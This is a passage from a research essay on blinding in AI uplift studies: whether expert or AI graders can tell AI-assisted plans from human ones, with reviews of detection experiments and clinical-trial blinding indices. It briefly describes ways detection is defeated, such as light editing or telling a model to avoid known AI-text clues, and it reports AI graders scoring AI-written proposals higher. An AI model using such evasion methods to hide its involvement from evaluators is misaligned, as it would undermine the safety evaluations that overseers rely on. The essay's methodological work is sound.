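Editing, by contrast, raised lexical diversity only slightly and reduced entropy. The most consistent change was a fall in the proportion of content words, such as nouns and verbs, relative to function words, such as "the" and "of". This feature had contributed little to identifying AI-written text. The AUC for telling edited texts from human ones was 0.80, and when the researchers added edited text as a third category, the classifier mislabeled it as human writing far more often than as AI writing. A neural network trained specifically to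 detect editing reached 0.97, so editing does leave other traces. But a human grader is unlikely to notice most of them and cannot perceive entropy by reading.

More of the model's style seems to remain when a model writes the draft and a person edits it. Da Silva and colleagues analyzed 869 sessions in which people revised either a human abstract or an AI one. The participants made about 300 individual edits per session, but the differences between the two kinds of abstract remained.

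Wording is an unreliable guide to how much a model contributed. Rajendhran and colleagues tested Pangram, a commercial AI detector, on human essays to which a model had made only minor corrections, and it flagged 54.6% of them. It flagged only 8% of the 50 stories they had asked people to write from scratch, following outlines of AI-written stories. In an uplift study, someone who worked out a whole plan alone and asked the model to tidy the English could look heavily assisted. A participant could also learn the one crucial step from the model, write the plan in their own words, and pass for a member of the control arm.

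### How an AI policy showed up in peer reviews

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of this still holds when people decide for themselves how to use a model. The researchers ran an experiment with the organizers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had more than 17,000 reviewers. Some reviewers had to follow a conservative policy that banned language models, while others followed a permissive policy that let them use models to understand papers and polish their writing but not to judge a paper or draft a review. Most reviewers and authors had a say in which policy applied to them, but the researchers assigned it at random for some of those who would accept either.

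Papers under the permissive policy received reviews that were about 7% longer. The researchers also compared reviews of the same 940 papers by people randomly assigned to each policy. The permissive reviews were longer by 199 characters on average, roughly two lines of text. But lengths varied so much that, if the differences follow a bell curve, a reader who always guessed that the longer review was the permissive one would be right only about 53% of the time.

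Pangram did only a little better. It classified 48.2% of the reviews from people randomly assigned to the conservative policy as human-written, compared with 35.4% from those assigned to the permissive one. With equal numbers of reviews from each group, a reader who guessed "permissive" whenever Pangram reported any AI text would be right about 56% of the time.

One reason is that many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the conservative policy admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a way it did not allow. The detector Pangram classified fewer than half of the first group's reviews as human-written, which suggests that the group's true figure was higher. But the conservative policy allowed ordinary grammar checkers, and a detector that flags lightly corrected essays may well flag grammar-checked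 reviews too.

The policies had almost no effect on paper scores or acceptance decisions. The senior reviewers who oversaw the process rated reviews of papers under the permissive policy 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and adjusting for length removed about half of that difference. Rated quality did not differ in the comparison within the same papers.

An uplift study should produce a bigger contrast between its arms than ICML did. Participants in the AI arm can let the model write everything, and researchers can watch the control arm much more closely than a conference can watch thousands of reviewers at home. The ICML results are better evidence about what happens when people in the AI arm mostly use the model to polish their own writing and people in the control arm often cheat.

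### What Zhang and colleagues found in their participants' writing

The best evidence from an uplift study comes from Zhang and colleagues, who gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds answered mostly multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and without. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did coding and design tasks, and each person worked either with models or without them throughout. Those with access could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

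Models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and people with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed the comparison. The control arm did better only on a long virology design task, scoring 0.582 to the AI arm's 0.534, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect the AI arm did no better on this task because they gave everyone the key scientific paper.

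Models working alone often did better than people who used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 0.492 and participants with models scored 0.253. Participants who always copied the best model's answers would have scored about as well as that model, so many must have used their own judgment, chosen weaker models or asked poor questions.

Zhang and colleagues then used automated text measures and a language model to compare the writing in the two conditions. The model was not told which condition each response came from. The table shows the differences, adjusted for participant and question.

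| Feature of a response | Difference with model access | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | +37.8 | 23.8 to 51.0 |
| Step-by-step lists | +0.22 | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| Sources listed | +0.38 | 0.27 to 0.50 |
| Connecting words such as "therefore", share of text | +0.8 percentage points | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Technical terms, share of text | −0.5 percentage points | −0.8 to −0.1 |
| Clarity, in standard deviations | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.02 |

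Length and lists differed most noticeably. The other differences would be hard to spot in a single response. In a 100-word text, an increase of 0.8 percentage points in connecting words adds less than one word such as "therefore". The fall in technical terms is surprising, since a grader might expect a chatbot's answer to contain more jargon. After adjustment, responses from people with models were slightly less alike than those from people without them, so there was no sign of a uniform AI style that graders could easily learn.

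These figures are weaker evidence about graded answers than they first appear, because much of the text seems to have come from participants' notes about their work. The examples that Zhang and colleagues published are reflections that people wrote after each task. People with models got an extra set of suggested questions for these reflections, about what they had used the models for, so some of the additional length may be replies to those questions. Several of the published reflections name the model, which would unblind any grader but wouldn't normally happen in a finished plan.

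### What weakens the cues

Newer models write differently, so a grader's list of suspicious words can go out of date within a year or two. "Crucial" fell from 9.9% of MDPI abstracts in 2024 to 7.9% in 2025, while "enhance" rose from 8.9% to 11.6%. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, found that words such as "delve" and "intricate" rose sharply into 2024 and then fell. It attributes the decline mainly to newer models no longer overusing them, because authors trying to hide AI help would presumably have dropped all of the well-known words, but only some became less common. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) also found that the telltale words changed from one generation of models to the next.

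More general features of style last longer, but they too are weaker in some models. When Shan and colleagues tested their classifier on one model at a time, it correctly sorted 99% of texts for the small model Qwen 7B and 92% for the larger Qwen 72B. The figure was only 79% for GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-5.4-mini, and 82% for Gemini-3-Flash. All of these models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, for which the figures could be lower still.

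Control participants can also make the two groups harder to tell apart by using AI anyway. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that participants recruited online were told not to use outside models, but some pasted in text that had very likely come from one. It cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of online crowd workers use language models for writing tasks. Close supervision helps, and few of Hong and colleagues' control participants reported using AI. But supervision can't stop people from picking up a chatbot's habits. Holzwarth and colleagues point to evidence that people have started to copy these habits in speech, and that some writers now deliberately avoid the words that models favor. They don't know which tendency is stronger.

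Finally, short answers have little room for style. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI help in 89% of whole papers at the end of 2025, but in only 40% of random 255-word passages from them. Most of Zhang and colleagues' task sets consisted of multiple-choice questions, whose answers contain no style cues. The plans that participants in some misuse trials spend days writing have the most room for them.

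## How often can expert readers tell?

A grader has to notice style while reading one plan at a time, whereas software can measure it across thousands of texts. The best evidence on whether graders can do this comes from experts who judged whether a person or a model had written each of a set of technical plans or scientific texts. Their accuracy ranged from worse than guessing to nearly perfect.

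### Physics proposals on a shared template

Liu and colleagues ran the test that most resembles the grading of plans in an uplift study. An expert supplied a title, a background paragraph and a goal for each of eight research projects in physics, astrophysics and cosmology. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page proposal without AI, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one from the same material. This produced 8 human proposals and 24 AI ones.

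The researchers removed many easy cues. Every proposal had the same four headed sections, including a method section of under 300 words with at most five steps. ChatGPT corrected typos and grammar in the human proposals, changing as little else as possible, and all 32 proposals had the same visual format.

Four faculty members or senior postdocs, all authors on the study, read every proposal. For each one, they first recorded whether they thought a human or an AI had written it, then scored it from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, resources and feasibility. Nobody told them how many proposals of each kind there were.

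The reviewers recognized 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones. The most accurate reviewer classified 88% of the proposals correctly, and the least accurate 59%. Claude's proposals were harder to recognize (72%) than ChatGPT's (84%), but each figure comes from only 32 judgments, so the difference is just four judgments.

The reviewers also used cues other than timelines, tools and citations. They suspected a model when a plan looked "too clean", followed a tight five-step template or relied on machine-learning buzzwords. They suspected a person when a plan used odd jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs", had a narrow and feasible scope, said "we", or mentioned an instrument associated with a particular institute. But they often disagreed, and the same feature could suggest a human to one reviewer and AI to another. One reviewer admitted guessing "AI" because they had already labelled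 two plans as human. A grader in an uplift study could reason the same way if they thought they knew how many people were in each arm.

The grammar corrections may have made the human proposals harder to recognize. Even light corrections can set off an AI detector, as described earlier, so some human proposals that reviewers took for AI may have contained some of a model's wording. But the human authors were specialists, and reviewers could tell they were human from their jargon and citations. A novice in an uplift study would have less specialist knowledge to show.

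The reviewers gave the human proposals an average score of 3.52 and the AI proposals 3.51. They preferred the human proposal in five of the eight projects, and the AI proposals did best where the expert had written a weak plan. Suspicion could still have affected the scores. If the AI proposals were better, for example, a penalty for sounding like AI could have canceled out their advantage.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

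Overall, the four reviewers were right about 77% of the time. This is only slightly better than answering "AI" every time, which would have been right 75% of the time because three quarters of the proposals came from AI.

The average of the reviewers' accuracy on AI proposals and their accuracy on human proposals is a better measure than overall accuracy. Always answering "AI" identifies 100% of the AI proposals and none of the human ones, for an average of 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The reviewers scored 75.5% on this measure, so they had real skill, although their overall accuracy barely shows it.

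Accuracy can also understate how well a reader tells the two kinds of proposal apart. The least accurate reviewer was right 59% of the time, well below the 75% they would have scored by labeling every proposal as AI. But a reviewer who recognized 7 of the 8 human proposals and 12 of the 24 AI ones would also be right 59% of the time, and those two recognition rates average 69%.

The likelihood that a guess of "AI" or "human" is right also depends on the mix of texts. Liu and colleagues' reviewers were right about 89% of the time when they said "AI" but only about 53% of the time when they said "human". If they had read equal numbers of each kind and recognized them at the same rates, the figures would have been 74% and 78%.

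Arms in uplift studies are often unequal in size. In the RAND study, eight of the 12 main teams had a model, so an adjudicator who guessed that every plan had AI help would have been right two thirds of the time.

### AI reviewers recognized every proposal and scored the AI ones higher

Liu and colleagues also gave AI models the proposals and the same instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly classified all 32 proposals as written by a human or by AI. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognized every human proposal but only 67% of the AI ones. The stronger models gave much the same reasons as the human reviewers but applied them more consistently.

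A perfect result on eight human proposals is limited evidence, because a reader who mistook 30% of human proposals for AI would still get all eight right about 6% of the time. The models also had all the proposals at once, which made a shared template easier to spot.

The AI reviewers' scores may matter more for uplift studies than their guesses. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI proposals an average of 4.47 and the human ones 3.59. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave averages of 4.41 and 3.47. Both models scored the human proposals about the same as the human reviewers did, so nearly all of their disagreement with those reviewers was about the AI proposals. The gap was more than a point for clarity and structure but 0.6 to 0.75 points for the choice of methods. Neither model favored proposals from its own developer.

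An uplift study that used a grader like this could report a gain of almost a full point out of five where human experts saw none. The gap doesn't seem to require the model to recognize the author. Sonnet 4.6 failed to identify a third of the AI proposals but still scored those half a point higher on average than the human ones, and the gap remained when Liu and colleagues had a model score every proposal before guessing who wrote it. The models may reward a familiar style. They may also have noticed strengths that the human reviewers missed, which can't be ruled out because nobody carried out the projects to see which plans worked.

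### A briefed reader and 120 research introductions

*Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, 2026) examines how introductions to research articles build their arguments. An introduction typically establishes a topic, points out a gap in earlier work and then presents the new study. The researchers had four models write new introductions for 76 published linguistics articles, using each article's content and the works it cited.

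They then asked a student researcher from outside the project to read 60 of the original introductions and 60 that Claude Opus 4.8 had written for the same articles. The student read them one at a time, with the two versions of each introduction at least 20 places apart, and did not know how many of each kind there were. The student classified 108 of the 120 correctly, mistaking six of the originals for Claude's and six of Claude's for originals.

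The student also recorded one or more reasons for each judgment, citing the structure of the argument for 118 judgments and writing style for only 15. The structures did differ. Human authors left out one of the three stages entirely in 28% of the articles, whereas the models almost always included all three. About a third of the human introductions opened by discussing earlier research, compared with at most 12% of any model's.

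This result shows what one well-prepared student could do, not how well an ordinary grader would do. Before starting, the student had read a guide to analyzing introductions and a summary of how the models' introductions differed from the human ones. The summary came from the same collection of articles as the test, so it prepared the student for this test in particular. This preparation also explains why the student relied so heavily on structure.

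The student's detection rate depended on the prompt. Half of the AI introductions came from a prompt that explained the three stages and told the model they could appear in any order. The student recognized all 30 of these, but only 24 of the 30 from an ordinary prompt. The explanation made the model more likely to follow the textbook order, and 63% of the introductions from that prompt followed it exactly, compared with 13% of those from the ordinary prompt and 15% of the originals.

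Something similar could happen in an uplift study if participants paste the task instructions into a model and ask it to cover everything. The resulting plan would address every point in order. It would deserve credit for completeness under the rubric, but the grader could also guess from that completeness that the participant had AI help.

### Data management plans that seemed more human than the real ones

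Experts can also be consistently wrong. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans*, Zeinali, O'Neil and colleagues (2026) tested 21 people, mostly data librarians and other research support staff. A data management plan tells a funder how researchers will store and share their data. Each expert read one plan from a real grant proposal, one by GPT-4.1 and one by the open model Llama 3.3. They rated each plan, then said whether a human or a model had written it.

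Fifteen of the 21 experts recognized the Llama plan and 14 recognized the human one, but only three recognized the GPT plan. If they had guessed by tossing coins, a result that low would have happened less than once in a thousand tries. So the experts had an idea of what a human plan looks like, and the GPT plan fit it better than the human plan did.

The experts may have assumed that a good plan must have a human author. Nineteen of the 21 were satisfied with the GPT plan, compared with nine for the human plan and four for the Llama plan. This can't be the whole explanation, because the experts found almost as many errors in the human plans as in the Llama plans (147 and 153 in total), yet most of them identified both correctly.

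The study used only ten sets of plans, and each expert saw one plan of each kind. Most of the experts also said they did not use AI tools in their work. Even so, the result suggests that graders' guesses could be wrong more often than right. If graders in an uplift study thought that the best plans came from people working alone, they would mostly suspect the control arm of having had AI help.

### Abstracts that a model only edited

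All of these tests compare human texts with texts written entirely by a model. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) included text that a model had only edited, which is closer to what some participants in an uplift study would hand in. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rewrite the abstracts of machine learning papers from before ChatGPT's release and, separately, write a new abstract from the rest of each paper.

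Thirty-three readers with machine learning experience judged whether each abstract was human-written, AI-edited or entirely AI-written. They were right about 35 of 98 abstracts (36%), while random guessing would give about 33%. They judged 20 of the 33 entirely AI-written abstracts to be human-written.

The readers suspected at least some AI involvement in 67% of the edited abstracts and 56% of the human ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They had little reason for their suspicions. One reader attributed a human abstract's complicated phrasing to a model, and another thought a human abstract might be AI-written because it read like the work of a non-native speaker.

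Abstracts may be an especially hard test, because they are short and so conventional that human authors write formulaically too.

### Near-chance results and people who write with chatbots

In most studies, people do little better than chance. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. Only two of the 24 results for text were clearly above 50%. Average accuracy was 58% across studies of academic texts and application statements, where readers judge the author's ability. In one of these studies, 20 experienced oral surgeons were right only 54% of the time about full manuscripts in their own field.

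The review somewhat understates readers' ability because Ramos calculated each result's uncertainty from the number of readers rather than the number of judgments. The result of a study with two readers could therefore hardly ever count as clearly above chance, however many texts they read. In one such study, two people who rated applications to a physical therapy program identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

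In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) found that readers told AI texts from human ones better than chance on average, but that individuals varied widely. People who scored higher on a test of reasoning did better.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found a much bigger difference between people who often write with language models and people who don't. The researchers hired readers to judge whether English nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by AI, as half of them were, and to explain each decision in a paragraph. Four of the readers never used language models or used them only for things other than writing. They judged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones to be AI-written, so they could barely tell them apart, though they rated their confidence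 at 4 out of 5 on average.

Five others often used language models for editing, copywriting or similar work. Without any training or feedback, they recognized 93% of the AI texts among the same 60 articles and wrongly suspected only 3% of the human ones. They then read four more sets of 60 articles. The researchers tried to make the later sets harder by paraphrasing the AI articles, using newer models, and finally telling a model to avoid the clues that the five readers said they looked for. Across all 300 articles, a majority vote among the five was wrong about only one.

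Individual readers were less dependable. One recognized at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three sets, but only 17% after the researchers switched to OpenAI's newer o1-pro, and none of the disguised articles in the last set. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. Another reader, who had never used Claude, wrongly suspected that 30% of the human articles were AI-written in the set that included Claude's articles. A grader who knows one model's habits well can therefore make confident mistakes about another model's writing.

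Experience may not be why the five did so well. There were only nine readers, and people who edit for a living may have noticed style long before chatbots existed. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested 254 Czech speakers and found no clear link between how often they used AI and how well they did. All of Akpinar and colleagues' readers had also used language models, and most said they understood them well. Using a chatbot for coding or quick questions may teach people little about how it writes.

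### Other reasons the results disagree

The table shows how often readers in four of these studies thought AI was involved in each kind of text. The bigger the difference between the two columns, the better readers could tell the texts apart. For Akpinar and colleagues, the figures include abstracts that readers thought a model had only edited.

| Readers and texts | AI texts that readers called AI | Human texts that readers called AI |
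|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: four physicists, one-page proposals | 79% | 28% |
| Sadallah and colleagues: one briefed student, introductions | 90% | 10% |
| Zeinali and colleagues: 21 experts, plans by GPT-4.1 | 14% | 33% |
| Zeinali and colleagues: the same experts, plans by Llama 3.3 | 71% | 33% |
| Akpinar and colleagues: 33 readers, AI-written abstracts | 39% | 56% |
| Akpinar and colleagues: the same readers, AI-edited abstracts | 67% | 56% |

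Zeinali and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of model matters, because the same experts read plans by both models. In most other comparisons, several things differ at once.

Longer texts should be easier to recognize. The Czech readers saw passages of about 100 words and were right only 55% of the time without feedback, but the oral surgeons did no better with manuscripts of about 2,500 words. The surgeons may have been paying attention to the surgery, or may have rarely written with a chatbot. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same readers short and long versions of the same texts.

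Comparing texts also helps. According to Milička and colleagues, Chein and colleagues found that readers were more accurate when they saw a human text and an AI text side by side than when they saw one at a time. Liu and colleagues' reviewers had a similar advantage because they could compare four proposals for each project.

Readers also do better if they know what to look for, and feedback can teach them. After each pair of texts, half of the Czech readers found out whether they had been right. They averaged 65% accuracy, and their odds of being right rose by about 5% with each pair. Readers without feedback did not improve. They were least accurate when they felt most confident, and more than half of their highest-confidence answers were wrong. Many seem to have assumed that the more readable text was the human one. Brief instruction before a test may help less than feedback during it.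 *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training raised accuracy to only about 55%.

Finally, people may not notice AI text unless they are looking for it. Ramos describes an experiment in which women chatted with a partner who might be a person or an AI. Those who knew this in advance were right 85% of the time, and those who didn't were right 52% of the time. The experiment had only 21 participants, and a conversation is very different from a written plan. But every study in the table asked readers to look for AI, so a grader who is busy checking the science might notice less.

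### What carries over to uplift studies

Graders in uplift studies probably have a harder task than most of these readers. A model wrote every AI text that Liu, Sadallah and Zeinali and their colleagues used, but AI-arm participants write some of their answers themselves. Graders' success will therefore depend partly on how many participants let the model do the writing.

In other ways graders have an easier task. They usually know the study is about AI help, so they have some reason to look for it even if nobody asks them to. They may also read dozens of answers to the same task. If seven plans share an unusual order of steps or the same unnecessary precaution, a grader may suspect a common source, even if no single plan would have looked suspicious on its own. Liu and colleagues' reviewers had less chance to spot such a pattern, because they saw only three AI proposals per project, each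 from a different model.

But graders can learn to recognize a pattern without learning whether it is a sign of AI help. Nobody tells them whether their guesses are right, and the Czech readers did not improve without that feedback. A grader who relies on a mistaken rule may suspect the control arm more than the AI arm, as Zeinali and colleagues' experts suspected the human plans more than GPT's.

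A study with only one or two graders might conclude that its blinding had mostly worked or that it had failed, depending on whether it hired the least or the most accurate of Liu and colleagues' reviewers. Using a panel makes the result depend less on who is hired, but a panel may also be better at recognizing AI help, especially if its members discuss each plan, as RAND's did. Russell and colleagues' five frequent users noticed different things, which is partly why their majority vote was so accurate.

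A reasonable guess is that experts grading long plans written mostly by a model would recognize 60% to 80% of the answers in each arm. The figure could be close to 50% if participants used the model mainly to look things up, and above 90% if the graders write with chatbots every day. Researchers could easily ask graders about their experience with chatbots, and the answers would help readers interpret a trial's results, especially as more experts start using chatbots in their own writing.

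## How can a study test whether its graders guessed the arm?

Researchers can find out how well their graders recognize AI help by asking them to guess which arm each answer came from. In clinical trials, researchers similarly ask patients, doctors or outcome assessors which treatment they think each patient received, then compare the guesses with the truth. In an uplift study, each grader would choose "AI arm", "control arm" or "don't know" for every answer.

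Suppose graders made one guess about each of 80 answers, with these results:

| Graders' guess | 40 AI-arm answers | 40 control answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 28 | 8 |
| Control arm | 6 | 24 |
| Don't know | 6 | 8 |

The graders guessed the arm correctly for 52 of the 80 answers, or 65%. But that figure counts "don't know" as a mistake and doesn't show whether graders suspected one arm more than the other. Trial statisticians therefore use a blinding index, a number computed from the guesses that measures how well blinding worked.

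### Bang's index and James's index

Kolahi, Bang and Park (2009), in *Towards a proposal for assessment of blinding success in clinical trials*, describe two such indices as complementary. Bang's index covers one arm at a time:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all responses

In the example, the index is (28 − 6)/40 = 0.55 for the AI arm and (24 − 8)/40 = 0.40 for the control arm. The index would be 1 if every guess were right, −1 if every guess were wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses were equally common. If graders never answer "don't know" and recognize 60% to 80% of the answers in an arm, the index for that arm is between 0.2 and 0.6.

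James's index gives one number for the whole study. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, set out the general formula, which can handle more than two arms. With two arms it simplifies to:

James's index = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *w* ÷ (2*e*)

Here *d* is the share of responses that are "don't know", *w* is the share of definite guesses that are wrong, and *e* is the share that would be wrong if the guesses had nothing to do with the true arms. In the example, 14 of the 80 responses were "don't know", so *d* is 0.175. Of the 66 definite guesses, 14 were wrong, so *w* is 0.21. If the graders had assigned the same guesses to answers at random, about 33 of the 66 would have been wrong, so *e* is 0.50. The index is therefore 0.35.

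James's index is 0 if every guess is right, 0.5 if graders guess at random without ever answering "don't know", and 1 if they always answer "don't know". Researchers usually accept values above 0.5 for James's index and from −0.2 to 0.2 for Bang's. The example fails both tests, but Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call these cutoffs ad hoc and recommend focusing more on the estimate and its uncertainty. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* (2012) also criticizes threshold-based verdicts, partly because small changes in the responses can reverse them. With 40 answers in an arm, changing one guess from wrong to right raises Bang's index by 0.05.

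Both indices can miss a real problem when most graders are unsure. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give an example with 100 people in each arm, of whom 15 guess correctly and 85 say they don't know. James's index is 0.85 and Bang's is 0.15 in each arm, so blinding passes both tests even though every definite guess was right. In an uplift study, the 15 correct guesses might come from answers with obvious traces of pasted text. A study should therefore publish the full table of guesses as well as the indices.

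How often people say "don't know" also depends on how they are asked. In *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) describe a heart trial in which 29% of patients at one hospital and 72% at another chose that answer. They recommend removing the option and telling people with no idea to pick an arm at random, although they acknowledge that some may then skip the question.

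A reasonable compromise is to let graders answer "don't know" and then ask those who do to guess anyway. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues include data from a 1994 trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs that did this with its participants. Among the unsure participants who guessed, 48% of those taking the drug and 44% of those taking a placebo thought they were taking the drug, so they had little idea which they were taking. If unsure graders in an uplift study guessed the right arm far more often than chance, researchers would know that some of them had recognized it despite answering "don't know".

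### Why each arm needs its own index

The trial *Effect of percutaneous electrical stimulation with high-frequency alternating currents at 30 kHz* shows that results from one arm alone can mislead. Both the participants and the person evaluating them guessed who had received real stimulation and who had received a sham. In the real-stimulation group, Bang's index was 0.46 for participants and 0.48 for the evaluator, so the two seemed about equally unblinded. But in the sham group, it was −0.44 for participants and 0.46 for the evaluator. Participants had mostly believed the stimulation was real whether or not it was, whereas the evaluator could often tell the difference.

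Graders might behave like those participants. If they guessed that 28 of the 40 answers in each arm had AI help and 6 didn't, and were unsure about the other 6, Bang's index for the AI arm would be 0.55, as in the worked example. Only the control arm's index, now −0.55, would show that they couldn't tell the arms apart.

*Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios* (Bang, 2016) found that, in simulated trials, there was little bias when people in both arms guessed at random or when people in both arms tended to guess that they got the treatment. Bias was much larger when people guessed correctly in one arm and at random in the other, and larger still when they guessed correctly in both.

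Researchers can summarize both arms in one number with the belief gap, which measures how much more strongly graders believe that AI-arm answers had AI help than that control answers did. A guess of "AI arm" counts as 1, "control arm" as 0 and "don't know" as 0.5, and the gap is the average for AI-arm answers minus the average for control answers. In the example, these averages are 0.775 and 0.30, so the belief gap is 0.475. The gap is always half the sum of the two Bang indices. It also equals Petroff and colleagues' own index when they divide "don't know" responses equally between the arms.

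The belief gap is especially useful when the arms differ in size. If graders know that two thirds of the participants had a model, as in RAND's main teams, they may guess "AI" more often for that reason alone. This raises Bang's index in the AI arm and lowers it in the control arm, but the belief gap stays at zero if graders can't tell the answers apart.

The separate indices are still worth reporting because they show which answers the graders suspected. If graders suspect half of the control answers, any penalty they give for sounding like a chatbot will lower some of the control arm's scores too.

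### Many guesses by a few graders

If the 40 guesses about AI-arm answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the index of 0.55 would be about 0.32 to 0.78. But uplift studies often have only a few graders, and each grader's guesses tend to be alike. Suppose four graders each read ten of the AI-arm answers and guessed "AI" for 10, 9, 5 and 4 of them. Replacing the grader who guessed "AI" 10 times with another who guessed it 4 times would cut the total from 28 to 22, so the result depends heavily on who the graders are.

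Statisticians can allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of guesses per grader and *r* is the correlation between guesses by the same grader. With ten guesses per grader and a modest correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large, and the interval widens to between about 0.17 and 0.93.

Grading more answers doesn't make up for having few graders. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) had ten cardiologists review 3,495 heart scans, each with an initial measurement by either an AI system or a human sonographer. The cardiologists guessed the source correctly for 32% of scans and wrongly for 24%, and were unsure about the rest. Bang's index was below 0.1 in both arms. The standard formula gives a narrow interval for the AI arm, 0.04 to 0.11, but it treats all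 the guesses as independent, so the interval can't be used to predict how well ten other cardiologists would have guessed.

An assessor's habit of guessing one arm can look like unblinding in that arm. *Transcutaneous spinal cord stimulation combined with robotic-assisted body weight-supported treadmill training* reports a trial in which an assessor was unsure about 20 of 27 patients and guessed "sham" for six of the other seven. The paper concludes from Bang's index that the assessor was blinded for patients who had real stimulation but not for those who had the sham. A simpler explanation is that someone who usually guesses "sham" will usually be right about sham patients.

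An uplift study should publish each grader's guesses separately and calculate its uncertainty by resampling whole graders. If several graders read the same answers, it should resample answers too, because a leftover chatbot phrase in one answer could alert everyone who reads it. Adding graders helps more than asking the same few for more guesses.

Any check is imprecise when the arms are small. With ten answers per arm, as in some of Anthropic's trials, an index of 0 would have a confidence interval of about −0.6 to 0.6 even if the guesses were independent. A developer that runs several similar trials could learn more by combining the graders' guesses across them.

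### Graders may guess "AI" because an answer is good

The main objection to testing whether graders guessed the arm is that correct guesses may result from uplift itself. Even with every style cue removed from the answers, graders who know that the study tests whether a model helps, and expect that it does, could guess "AI" for every plan they scored at 12 or more out of 20 and "control" for the rest. If the model does help, perhaps 28 of the 40 AI-arm plans would reach 12 points, but only 10 of the 40 control plans would. Bang's index would then be 0.40 for the AI arm and 0.50 for the control arm.

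Both arms would look unblinded, although the graders had no information about either arm except the quality of the work. The graders had already scored the plans when they guessed, so their guesses could not have affected the scores. The more the model helped, the worse the blinding would appear, so a research team that discarded any trial with a high index would tend to discard those with the most uplift.

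The same kind of reasoning can hide unblinding. Graders who tend to attribute the best plans to people, as Zeinali and colleagues' experts did, might notice a chatbot's style in many answers but still guess "control" for the good ones. The two tendencies could cancel out, giving an index near zero even if suspicion had affected some scores.

David Sackett, a physician who helped found evidence-based medicine, argued in *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs* (2007) that blinded drug trials need not test for blindness. His reason was that by the end of a trial, people have hunches about whether the treatment works, and a test cannot separate those hunches from a failure of blinding.

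Evidence from back pain trials is ambiguous in the same way. In *Blinding, sham, and treatment effects in randomized controlled trials for back pain*, Freed, Williams and colleagues (2021) combined 40 trials and found that treatments appeared more effective where participants guessed their group more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). Freed and colleagues acknowledge that patients who knew they had the real treatment may have reported less pain because they expected to, but also that treatments that worked well may have made it obvious who was getting them.

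### Why CONSORT dropped the check

The objection helped change CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting randomized trials. Its 2001 version recommended that researchers report how they assessed the success of blinding. In 2009, Kolahi, Bang and Park urged CONSORT to require this for every blinded trial. But the *CONSORT 2010 Statement* removed the request, citing a lack of evidence that the practice helped and theoretical doubts about whether such assessments could be valid.

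Some trial methodologists thought this went too far. In *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, Webster, Bishop and colleagues accept that the check can mislead but question whether researchers should dismiss it so quickly. According to Freed and colleagues, a 2020 checklist for trials with placebo or sham treatments added an item on reporting such tests, after the experts who developed it agreed that the tests were essential.

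The current guideline still doesn't ask for a test. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives much the same reason as Sackett: participants and doctors often know how the patient fared, so a correct guess may reflect an accurate assumption about the treatment. But it encourages researchers who do run a test to report the results in full, with the test's limitations. It adds that checking the blinding before a trial begins can help researchers prevent unblinding.

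Few blinded trials check whether people guessed the arm. Sackett cites two reviews in which only 2% and 8% of them had done so. When Freed and colleagues searched for back pain trials, only 33 of 883 candidate articles from their main searches contained usable guesses by participants.

Tests of outcome assessors, whose role is closest to that of graders, are even rarer. Among 90 published reports of trials that tested blinding, 58 tested participants, 36 tested care providers and only 15 tested outcome assessors. So it is normal by medical standards that published uplift studies don't report graders' guesses about the arm. But style cues make the arm easier for graders to recognize than it is for most outcome assessors.

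### How to separate style from quality

Researchers running an uplift study can answer Sackett's objection by showing the same plan to another reader, cutting it into pieces or rewriting it. Most drug trials can't do this, because a second patient can't experience the first patient's recovery.

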